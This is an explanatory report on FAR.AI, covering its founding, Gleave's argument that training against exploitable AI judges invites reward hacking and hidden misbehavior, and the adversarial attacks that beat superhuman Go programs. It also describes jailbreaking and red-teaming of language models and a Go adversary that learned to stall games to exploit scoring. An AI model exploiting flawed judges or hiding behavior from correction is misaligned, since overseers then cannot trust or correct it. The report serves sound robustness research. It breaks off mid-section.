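# FAR.AI: its research, the projects and researchers it supports, and its events

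## What FAR.AI is and why it began with robustness

FAR.AI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches the safety and security of artificial intelligence. Its best-known result is that superhuman programs for the board game Go lose to much weaker opponents that exploit their blind spots. Since July 2026 it has published a ranking of how well leading language models resist misuse. It also runs a shared office for other researchers, makes grants, holds conferences, and tests AI models for governments and for the companies that build them.

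Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI in July 2022. Gleave, the chief executive, earned a PhD in AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked briefly at Google DeepMind, according to AI Frontiers' profile *Adam Gleave*. Berzins came from business, and his FAR.AI page, *Karl Berzins*, lists a job as acting chief operating officer of Advanced Navigation, an Australian robotics and navigation company. He was also FAR.AI's chief operating officer until he became president, which the organization announced around the start of 2026 in a newsletter, *From Discovery to Deployment*.

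### Basic terms

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Designers can only train a system on something they can measure, and a system can score well on that measure without achieving the goal. In one experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. After training on their judgments, the hand hovered between the camera and the object, which looked to them like grasping.

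Robustness is how well a system keeps working under adversarial attack, which is a deliberate search for inputs that make it fail. It differs from skill. A Go program can beat every human champion and still lose to an odd sequence of moves that no champion would try. In an example from the University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology*, a little graffiti on a road sign is enough to fool a driverless car.

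Safeguards are the measures a developer puts in and around a model to stop it from helping with serious harm. A company might train its chatbot to refuse when a user asks how to make nerve gas, and add a second program that reads each answer and blocks any recipe that slips through. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these measures. A simple one disguises the request as a scene in a novel. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find and report its weaknesses. A red-teamer might try a few hundred disguises for the nerve-gas question and send the company the ones that worked. AI Frontiers reports that FAR.AI does this for OpenAI and other developers before they release models, and for governments afterwards.

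FAR.AI uses both "safety" and "security" for its work, and people draw the boundary between them differently. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes how the two research communities developed somewhat separately. An influential early account of AI safety focused mainly on accidents, in which a system does harm that nobody intended, and treated security as a neighboring field. Later safety researchers counted many security problems as safety problems, while some people in security consider safety part of their field. Robustness belongs to both fields, which helps explain why many of FAR.AI's research questions stayed the same even though its description of itself changed so much.

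### The original plan

Gleave announced the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) on July 6, 2022, in *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're Hiring!)*. The announcement listed four leaders, Gleave, Ethan Perez, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi, all doctoral students or recent graduates. It did not mention Berzins, whom FAR.AI now lists as a co-founder. FAR was at first legally a project of an existing charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund. It incorporated as a separate nonprofit in October 2022, according to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*. By the end of 2023 it had replaced its long name with FAR AI, later written FAR.AI.

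The four leaders had noticed that many academics and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no institution through which to hire them, while many capable engineers wanted to work on AI safety but had no way to enter the field. FAR would hire the engineers and lend them to the researchers, free of charge at first. The announcement compares this "technical team as a service" with the "operations as a service" offered by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which handled administration for university labs. FAR also intended to be more selective than BERI, picking the agendas it thought most promising if more researchers asked for help than it could serve.

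An early board member made the case for FAR in a forum comment. Only a few approaches to alignment had large teams, the board member wrote, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Many other ideas each had only one person or a team of two or three working on them. The board member thought that many of these could grow, but that the large organizations were understandably busy with their own agendas. FAR would provide some engineering help for a broad range of these ideas, see which worked, and put more resources into those.

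The board member reported a fair amount of demand for the service. *Operations Manager* (2022), a job notice from that July, lists six full-time staff and four core partners. The partners were Gleave, Emmons, Perez and Shi, so the first users of the service were the people who ran it. FAR was also trying out collaborations with several individual researchers and with the labs of two professors, Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge. This shows that the founders' own projects could use more hands, but it is weak evidence about demand from the long tail.

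### From incubating agendas to adoption

FAR.AI soon changed its original service model. In December 2023, *What's New at FAR.AI* described the organization as an "incubator and accelerator" that did most of its research in-house. The board member had earlier written that FAR might one day bring some or all of the research leads into the organization. By then FAR.AI also had a clearer rule for choosing projects, and looked for agendas that were too large for a lone researcher and not commercially interesting enough for a company.

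FAR.AI's current "About" page calls it an "AI security research and adoption non-profit" and divides its operating model into five parts. In foundational research, FAR.AI's own team develops new ideas. In field building, it uses events and grants to draw other researchers to those ideas. In applied research, it takes the best ideas from the wider field and builds prototypes at close to the scale of the leading models. In adoption, it works to get the results into use through testing and consulting for developers, technical help for governments, and meetings of decision makers. The fifth part, incentives, consists of public rankings of models and advice to governments, both meant to give companies a reason to invest in safety.

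This is almost the reverse of the 2022 plan. The Fund took ideas from outside and supplied the staff, whereas FAR.AI now starts with its own ideas and tries to get outsiders to adopt them. In the 2022 plan, the problem was also different: good ideas lacked engineers, so an idea succeeded once it had a proper team. The current page describes a gap between research and adoption. By that standard, a well-staffed agenda that produces many papers has still failed if no developer or government uses the results.

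The danger that FAR.AI talks about most has also changed. Its founders wanted in 2022 to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently wrecks its prospects. FAR.AI still works on problems of that kind, such as deception by AI systems, but *From Discovery to Deployment* opens with near-term harm. It reports that people had used language models in 2025 for terrorist planning, state-sponsored cyberattacks and psychological operations, and that policymakers had stopped treating the threat as abstract. The new label is recent, since in January 2026 *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* still described the organization's purpose as making advanced AI "safe, robust, and aligned with human values", a description that doesn't mention security.

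Adoption and incentives conflict slightly, since FAR.AI may take money from a company whose models it also ranks in public. Its published policy caps income from for-profit AI developers at 10% of total revenue. It may sign agreements that keep its tests of unreleased models confidential, but it promises never to give up its freedom to comment on models that are already public. These rules protect the rankings reasonably well, but they also mean that some of the adoption work will stay confidential and that outsiders will have trouble judging how much it achieves.

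### The 2023 argument for robustness

The launch announcement listed robustness as one of three research topics, along with learning from rewards and demonstrations, and training language models with feedback in words. Gleave made the case for robustness in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), and by the end of that year FAR.AI was listing robustness first.

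The argument starts with how developers train AI systems. Because people cannot grade millions of outputs, developers train a second model to predict the grades people would give, and use it to grade the first model's outputs. Gleave calls the model being trained the main system and any model that helps train or check it a helper. A helper that grades outputs can also be called a judge.

If the judge makes mistakes, its score for an output *y* is *s(y) = v(y) + e(y)*, where *v* is the grade the output deserves and *e* is the judge's error. Training changes the main system to raise *s*, whether the increase comes from *v* or from *e*. If some strange output has a very large *e*, a strong enough search for high scores will tend to find it, and the main system then earns its reward by exploiting the flaw, even without intending to cheat. Gleave points out that the "adversary" may be just the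 simple procedure that adjusts a network's parameters.

Something like this already happens with language models. Their judges give high scores to certain kinds of gibberish, so developers penalize the main system for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximizes the average of *s(y)* minus *β·D*, where *D* measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from the original model's (usually by KL divergence) and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. A large *β* keeps the model away from outputs that the judge scores wrongly, but it also keeps the model from learning much.

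The severity of the problem should depend on how able the main system is to exploit its helper and how strongly training pushes it to do so. Gleave gave five families of methods subjective ratings on both.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned judge | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight: AI helps people to judge work they could not check alone | Medium | High | High |
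| Imitation learning: the model copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification: copies of an imitation-trained model work on a question together, and a new model learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools: tests and inspections of the model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The top two rows come out worst because training directly maximizes the judge's grade. Imitation is safer because the target is a fixed set of human examples, but a model that only copies people ends up at roughly human level. Auditing tools give no grades for training to maximize, but Gleave worries that companies could still end up selecting for models that fool them. Few companies would throw away an expensive model after a failed audit. They would adjust the training and test again, and each round could produce a model that passes the test without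 being any safer.

This matters only if the helpers are vulnerable, and Gleave claimed that, to his knowledge, no machine-learning system that solves a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers had known about adversarial examples for nearly a decade. A system using DiffPure, a leading defense, classified 74% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 43% after an attacker had made tiny changes to the pixels. Defenses also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. In 2022 the best system with provable protection classified 84% of them correctly, a level that undefended systems had reached four years earlier. Gleave called this loss of accuracy a "robustness tax".

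These systems may have been vulnerable only because they were not very good. FAR.AI's researchers tested that explanation in Go, where they beat a superhuman program. Go has one winner, so programs are designed to hold up against an opponent, and the best ones also search many moves ahead before they play. If skill brought robustness anywhere, it should have done so there. The result is strong evidence against the idea that superhuman skill is enough to make a system robust. It is weaker evidence about whether broader systems would have the same trouble, and Gleave grants that findings in Go may not generalize.

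He then estimated whether and when robustness would be solved, by which he meant that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a lenient definition, since a system that an attacker could trick out of an extra 10% in a trade would still meet it. He gave a 20% chance that robustness is solved before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy), 45% that it is solved afterwards, and 35% that it never is. The last two add up to an 80% chance that developers will build the first such systems with the help of exploitable judges. He did not base these figures on a model or survey. His main reason to hope that defenders might eventually win was cryptography. For most of history people broke each other's ciphers, but the standard that the United States adopted in 2001 was still unbroken when he wrote.

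Gleave wanted some more work on making models robust, particularly studies of whether robustness keeps pace with ability as models grow. But many researchers had already worked on defenses, with modest results, and he was more excited about what he called fault-tolerant alignment, meaning training methods that still work when the judge has vulnerabilities. Similarly, in computer security, an engineer who cannot fix every bug in a program can still limit the program's permissions. In AI training, this could mean denying the main system access to helpers it doesn't need to query, or using several checks so different that one trick is unlikely to fool them all.

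### The objection from fresh human feedback

The hardest objection came from a reader's comment on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The reader argued that developers can keep retraining the judge on new human ratings of whatever the main system is currently producing. If the main system drifts toward gibberish that the judge overrates, human raters will see the gibberish in the next batch and mark it down, and the judge will learn from the correction. The judge therefore only has to be roughly right about the outputs that the current main system produces. On this view, a weak judge means that developers need more human ratings, and larger models seemed to need fewer of them.

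Gleave accepted the mechanism but doubted that it would need few enough ratings to be practical. The number of ratings stays manageable if a judge generalizes correctly from each correction, but it could grow exponentially if the judge needs a separate correction for most of its flaws. In that case, the company might as well have people grade the main system directly. Experience with adversarial training, in which developers train a system on attacks against it, suggested the second outcome, because the training made models harder to attack but still left them very vulnerable. Gleave saw no reason why corrections that arise as a by-product of ordinary training should work better than this deliberate effort.

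He also worried about what happens before the correction arrives. Until then, training rewards behavior that nobody wanted, and the correction may remove that behavior or teach the system to hide it better. He expected human ratings to run short in the cases that matter most. To make a model much better than people at some task, developers would have to train it for a long time beyond anything in the human examples. Fresh ratings for all of that training would cost too much, so they would rely on the judge instead. The essay adds that people can be fooled too, in which case the fresh ratings are also wrong.

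For work that people can check, the reader seems to have the stronger argument. Chatbots trained on human feedback did become more helpful and less toxic, as Gleave conceded. He even called himself a relative optimist who thought an enhanced version of the method might well be enough. The objection is much weaker for work that people cannot check, which is the essay's main concern. But there Gleave's reply rests on a conjecture that bad behavior can survive correction by becoming hidden, and he offered no experiment to support it. He did suggest avoiding the problem by returning the main system to an earlier saved version and retraining it each time the judge improves, so that it never keeps anything it learned from a mistaken reward. The resulting slowdown in training would be a fair measure of the disadvantage of using weak judges.

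Another doubt is that a system that falls for silly tricks has misunderstood something basic about the world, and so seems too incompetent to fear. Gleave agreed that such failures are a sign that dangerous AI is further off. But he argued that the danger comes from the capable system trained under an easily fooled judge, not from the judge itself.

His claim that no system withstands a serious attack looks weaker than it did in 2023. When FAR.AI opened its public ranking in July 2026, its testers failed to break the safeguards of two of the four models. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the ranking, the host introduced Gleave as having been "fairly bearish" about defenses against misuse until recently. But those safeguards face human attackers with limited time and money. The ranking did not test whether a judge used in training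 can withstand an automatic search that runs as long as the training does.

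## How weak programs beat superhuman Go AIs

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Go programs kept improving, and when Lee retired in 2019 he called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated", as Vice recounts. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed that a much weaker player could reliably defeat the strongest public program. The team came from FAR.AI, MIT, Berkeley and McGill.

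### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call a group dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones remain on the board.

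A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring used in the experiments, players get one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019. Its neural network has two outputs that matter for play. The policy head gives each possible next move a probability, which is roughly an initial estimate of where to play well. The value head estimates the chance of winning from a given position.

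KataGo then looks ahead with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations by repeatedly walking down from the current position until it reaches one that it has not yet examined. At a position *x* where it is KataGo's turn, the walk takes the move *c* with the highest value of

*V(c) + α·p(c)·√(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))*

Here *V(c)* is the average value estimate of the positions already examined after that move, *p(c)* is the policy head's probability for it, *S* is the number of positions examined from a given point onward, and *α* is a constant. The first term favors moves that have looked good so far, and the second favors moves with a high policy probability that the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the walk favors whatever looks worst for KataGo. Each walk adds one position to the tree, and "visits" are the number of positions examined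 before a move. KataGo usually plays the move it examined most.

The network learns by self-play, or playing games against itself. Training pushes the policy head toward the moves that the search favored and the value head toward the actual results. Better heads make the search stronger, which in turn gives the heads better targets. Training the version that the researchers attacked took at least 15,881 days of computing on a V100, a data-center graphics chip.

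Without search, this version plays at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, and that at 512 visits its rating is more than 600 points above the top human's, which would mean winning about 97% of games against that player. They reached these figures indirectly, through another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals and was slightly weaker than KataGo. "Superhuman" therefore describes KataGo's results against opponents who are trying to play good Go.

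### Training a program to beat one opponent

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the victim. They could run KataGo's network on any position and see its outputs, but they did not use its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has at least this much access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so it could not learn from its defeats.

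The training used KataGo's method with a few changes. The adversary played against KataGo instead of against itself, and it learned only from its own turns so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network started from random numbers and had only 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's.

The most important change was to the search. Ordinary tree search uses one network for both players, which works when a program plays itself. Against KataGo, it could discard a winning plan that relied on KataGo failing to defend an endangered group that most players would save. The adversary's search therefore used its own network on its own turns and drew the opponent's moves from KataGo's policy head. This models KataGo exactly when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it plays with search. The researchers also tried running KataGo's full search at each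 of its turns in the adversary's search, which is more accurate but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

A random network would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn little. The researchers therefore trained the adversary on a curriculum of gradually harder opponents. KataGo's developers publish old versions of the network, so the adversary could start against a weak early version and move to the next once it won more than half of its games. For the cyclic attack, described below, the researchers then gave the newest version increasing amounts of search, from 2 visits to 131,072, and raised the required win rate to 75%.

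### The pass attack and the scoring dispute

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. FAR.AI's *Pass attack* describes how the adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture these stones but passes instead, and the adversary then ends the game by passing too. Because the scattered stones touch the empty area around them, that area doesn't count as KataGo's, and the adversary wins with its corner.

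KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted, on average, a win by about 134 points, when it was one move from losing by 86.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reported only this attack, and many Go players were unimpressed. Human players agree at the end of a game on which stones are dead and remove them, and KataGo would then have won easily. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One* (2022), one player complained that the researchers had beaten the ruleset, not KataGo. Others suspected that KataGo passed early because of an option that lets it do so as a courtesy to human opponents.

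The researchers had, however, switched off the polite option, and KataGo lost under scoring rules that were at least as common in its training as any other set. One critic in the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* argued that the rules differed, but withdrew the claim after checking the definitions.

But the critics were right that the weakness hardly mattered in practice. Wu reported that he could not reproduce the losing pass once KataGo searched even a little. In the first version of the work, the researchers had claimed a win rate above 80% at 64 visits. When they repeated the tests with settings closer to normal match play, the attack worked at 8 visits only with the more accurate model of KataGo, which took more compute, and it stopped working by 32 visits.

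The team then blocked the attack by changing KataGo's code so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside its own completely secure territory. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The researchers trained a new adversary against this version, and by the end of November 2022 they had an attack that did not depend on scoring.

### The cyclic attack

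The new adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop. Training it took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. In the tests below, it used 600 visits per move and played against the unpatched KataGo, so it was not exploiting a side effect of the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
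| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The win rate against it at this setting is a rough estimate, since fifty games leave a margin of error of about twelve percentage points either way. To save time, KataGo also ran its search on 1,024 parallel threads in those games, which tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits. Even so, a player far above human level should almost never lose to an opponent this weak.

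FAR.AI's *Game analysis* examines one typical game, with comments by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits against a version of the adversary from slightly earlier in training. The adversary played poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human in its place would also have been well ahead.

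At move 20 the adversary began building a small square group. By normal standards the group was dead. Elsewhere the adversary stayed near the edges, which left the center to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helped later, because a program already strong in an area tends not to answer every move there.

From move 74, the adversary built a trap around its supposedly dead stones. KataGo had surrounded these stones, and over the next hundred or so moves its group closed into a ring around them while the adversary slowly built a second ring outside it. KataGo could have saved its group with a simple move at any time before move 189. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. After move 189, KataGo could no longer save the group. The game went on for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

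In games that KataGo loses this way, its estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth first. In one game, KataGo at 4,096 visits put its chances at 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250 and above 99% on move 254. The estimate was back at 99% on move 268 and fell below 1% on move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move.

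The adversary made mistakes too. In four of the ten losses that the team studied, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the ring. In some of these cases, the adversary's model of KataGo left out KataGo's search and so wrongly predicted that KataGo would keep ignoring the threat, which made an immediate capture seem unnecessary.

### Why loops confuse the network

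Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighboring points. To count a large group's liberties, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone. A stone might receive a count of three liberties from its east side, add one of its own, and pass four on to the west.

This works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the count can go around and include the same liberties again, so a group that is nearly out of liberties appears to have plenty. Counting correctly would require a more complicated method, and self-play did little to train the network to use one. Wu estimates in the LessWrong discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that large vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand.

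The best evidence for Wu's account comes from small changes to the board. Across many positions, Wu found that KataGo's error disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on almost identical positions with and without a ring. A few channels in the 26th layer differed sharply, while earlier layers did not. This shows a place in the network where the error appears, but not that the network counts liberties as Wu describes. Wu put his confidence in the general account at over 70%, and wrote in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that it was "definitely" not proven. FAR.AI later built a Go program on a different kind of network, and its *Vision transformer* reports that this program was also vulnerable, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation.

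Wu had already noticed around 2020 or 2021 that several Go programs misjudged rings. Wang and colleagues did not know this when they trained their adversary. Nobody had known that a player could repeatedly produce positions with rings and win with them.

Go programs had other known weaknesses. Many misread certain complicated openings and ladders, which are long forced chases across the board that beginners learn early. Wu had dealt with these in KataGo by adding a hand-written ladder reader and training the program on a large collection of opening variations. Such fixes require someone to know about the flaw first. Automatic attacks are useful because they can find serious flaws that nobody has identified.

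### An opponent that loses to beginners

The cyclic-adversary is a bad Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at the game, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to FAR.AI's *Human games*. He beat the pass-adversary by more than 250 points. The team also put the cyclic-adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank. These tests were slightly unfair, since its search modeled its human opponents as if they played like KataGo. But it also did poorly against some old versions of KataGo, so the researchers doubt a better model of people would have helped much.

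The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but professionals would easily beat the adversary. This relationship is called non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. A stronger Go program could also beat KataGo, but its win would reveal nothing about robustness. Since the adversary loses to novices, it must be winning by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

The result also counts against the hope that self-play would make strong Go programs hard to exploit. In idealized forms, self-play provably reaches a strategy that nobody can exploit. Other researchers had argued that in real games like Go, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A become less important as players get stronger. KataGo was very strong and still had a flaw that a novice-level player could use.

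Some critics replied that this was already known, and one wrote on Twitter that the failure of simple self-play to produce unexploitable strategies is textbook material. The researchers answered that most machine-learning experts they had consulted beforehand expected the attack to fail. The critic is right about the theory, but the theory doesn't predict how hard an exploit is to find or how much damage it does. It would hold even if the flaw lost KataGo only one point in a thousand games.

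More search helps KataGo only up to a point. Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary in those games was an earlier version that had trained against less search. The final version set traps that took more moves to play out. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the easier games. The team also let KataGo search a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

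### Other programs and human players

The researchers then tried the cyclic-adversary on two other superhuman programs without any further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. It used the same strategy as against KataGo, but was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its new opponents'. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* first took the low win rates as a sign that the problem was mostly KataGo's. One of the researchers replied that winning 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would suggest a player among the best 250 in the world, while this adversary loses to weak amateurs.

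The human games are more convincing evidence of a shared flaw. Pelrine studied the adversary's games, learned the method and used it without a computer's help. The player makes a small, barely alive group inside the program's area and lets the program surround it. The player then loosely encircles the program's surrounding stones and gradually takes away their liberties, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The program often plays elsewhere until it is too late to save the stones.

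Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customized KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS server. In the game he lost, the trick worked, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won a game in which he gave it a nine-stone handicap. A top professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

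News reports accurately called Pelrine an amateur, but the term may mislead. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares his rank to that of an international master in chess. He also had the adversary's game records and inside knowledge of the project. Still, others reproduced the method against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. A post in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions an ordinary club-level player who reported success around December 2022. Tseng (2023) emphasizes in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that people can understand the strategy. An attack that depended on an exact sequence of moves would be much easier to block and much less likely to work on other programs.

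### Whether the attack was cheap

Training the cyclic-adversary took the equivalent of about six years (2,223 days) on a single V100 GPU. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that this was too much computing to describe the result simply as humans beating KataGo. The post's author replied that a chess player who wins with a computer-found refutation of Magnus Carlsen's favorite opening has still beaten Carlsen. The commenter was not fully persuaded, because nobody gets to practice against a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

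That argument is mostly about who deserves credit, but the cost also matters for security. If the same ratio held for a language model that cost $1 billion to train, finding an exploit would cost $140 million, which few attackers could pay.

A useful attack needs less than that 14%, though. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. A still earlier version, at 4.7%, won about 65%. Much of the later computing went to running KataGo itself with large amounts of search. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the number used to train KataGo.

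The search for a flaw, which takes the larger share of the computing, also has to be done only once. Pelrine needed no computing to use the method, and neither did the players who copied it. A developer who relies on the expense of the search for protection therefore has to assume that whoever finds a flaw will keep it secret. In the case that worried Gleave, where an AI system trains against a flawed judge, the training itself searches for flaws, and the developer pays for it.

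### Press reception

The first attack received some coverage in November 2022, but the human victories drew much more. In early 2023 the Financial Times reported them as a surprise reversal of AlphaGo's victory, and other outlets repeated the story. Engadget mentioned the computer's role in its headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. PC Gamer joked in *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* that humans had now won 14 games out of probably several thousand.

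The trick works because KataGo's own group closes into a ring. Engadget and Vice both left this out, explaining the trick as making a large loop of stones around the opponent's group while distracting the program elsewhere. Surrounding a group is ordinary Go, and KataGo normally handles it well.

The Financial Times also wrote that the games exposed a weakness shared by most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT. Gleave told the newspaper that researchers using adversarial attacks commonly find flaws in AI systems, and that companies release large systems without adequate protection. But the Go experiments did not test a language model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

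## Three attempts to make Go AIs robust

The cyclic attack might have worked only because KataGo's developers had not trained it to withstand an attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. Newly trained adversaries beat all three, and most of the attacks that worked reliably again involved capturing a ring of stones.

### Why Go should be an easy case

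Go programs are so much stronger than people that they could play somewhat worse and still beat them. An attacker has few options because the rules limit the available moves. Defenses for image classifiers tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, but Go has no such trade-off in principle, because a perfect player would be both as strong as possible and impossible to exploit.

The defenders also knew what they had to fix. A person can explain both the cyclic attack and the defense against it to a novice in a few sentences. The defense is to capture the stones inside the ring, which have few liberties and cannot escape, before the opponent captures the ring.

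### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues proposed three definitions that separate exploitable flaws from ordinary defeats by a stronger player.

A program has human robustness if it never makes a game-losing blunder that a person would avoid. The precise definition uses an imaginary, all-knowing observer who watches the program play and can hand any of its decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if the observer cannot find a point where the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The observer picks the moment so that the human doesn't have to foresee the program's failures. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but could happen to block an attack.

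Training-compute robustness is the cost of training a successful attacker. For a program *π* that may still win up to a share *p* of the games, it is

*R(π, p) = the least compute that can train an adversary to beat π in at least a share 1 − p of games*

where the adversary may use no more compute per move than *π* does. Researchers can only put an upper limit on this number. A successful attack proves that its cost was enough, but someone may find a cheaper one. There is also a natural ceiling, because a program wins half its games against an equal. Anyone who can repeat the program's own training can therefore reach a 50% win rate at the program's own training cost, so a robust program should force attackers to spend a large fraction of that.

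Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program overcomes an adversary as the program gets more time to think. The researchers compare this with how quickly the program overcomes a copy of itself whose thinking time stays fixed. If KataGo needs far more added search to beat an adversary that plays Go badly than to beat its own copy, its search is not correcting the flaw that the adversary exploits very well.

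### Starting games from attack positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first defense in December 2022. He wrote a set of positions based on the cyclic attack and had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from them. The program played both sides, and its network learned from the results which side was winning. Wu later added positions that online players had found, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

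Early in 2023 Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's forum thread that the newest network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions shortly before the capture. A player who made the capture inevitable many moves earlier could probably still win. Wu expected the learning to "propagate backward" over several generations of networks, as accurate judgments of late positions gave the program better training targets for earlier ones.

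Later networks defended well against the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng's team then attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had received over twice as much of this special training. A retrained cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

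The team also looked for attacks that did not use rings. It took an early version of the original adversary, from before it discovered the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December network. Partway through training, the adversary began using repeated captures to prolong games until they reached the move limit. The training software scored these games as they stood, so the adversary could win by stalling in positions it would have lost if play had continued. Counting these games as losses cut their share from 59% to 22%, and the stalling stopped only when the team penalized it more heavily than the worst possible ordinary defeat.

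This adversary eventually discovered the gift attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already superhuman. In the attack, KataGo adds a stone to another of its stones for no good reason, and the adversary captures both. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but that would restore the board to its state before KataGo added the stone. A rule called positional superko forbids this, to prevent endless repetition. The adversary arranges the position so that KataGo's inability to recapture brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life.

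KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the points the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo. Wu examined the network's raw outputs and found that changing the superko rule in these positions did not change its predictions. Similar shapes turn up in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters, so the network may have learned to treat the gift as harmless. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, and more search corrects it much more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

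In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. The team then trained another cyclic adversary against the May network. This adversary built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training it because games against a deeper search required too much compute.

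### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu had trained KataGo mostly on positions from attacks that people had already found. The second defense, iterated adversarial training, was meant to keep finding new attacks automatically. Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended KataGo network from 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising, then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it.

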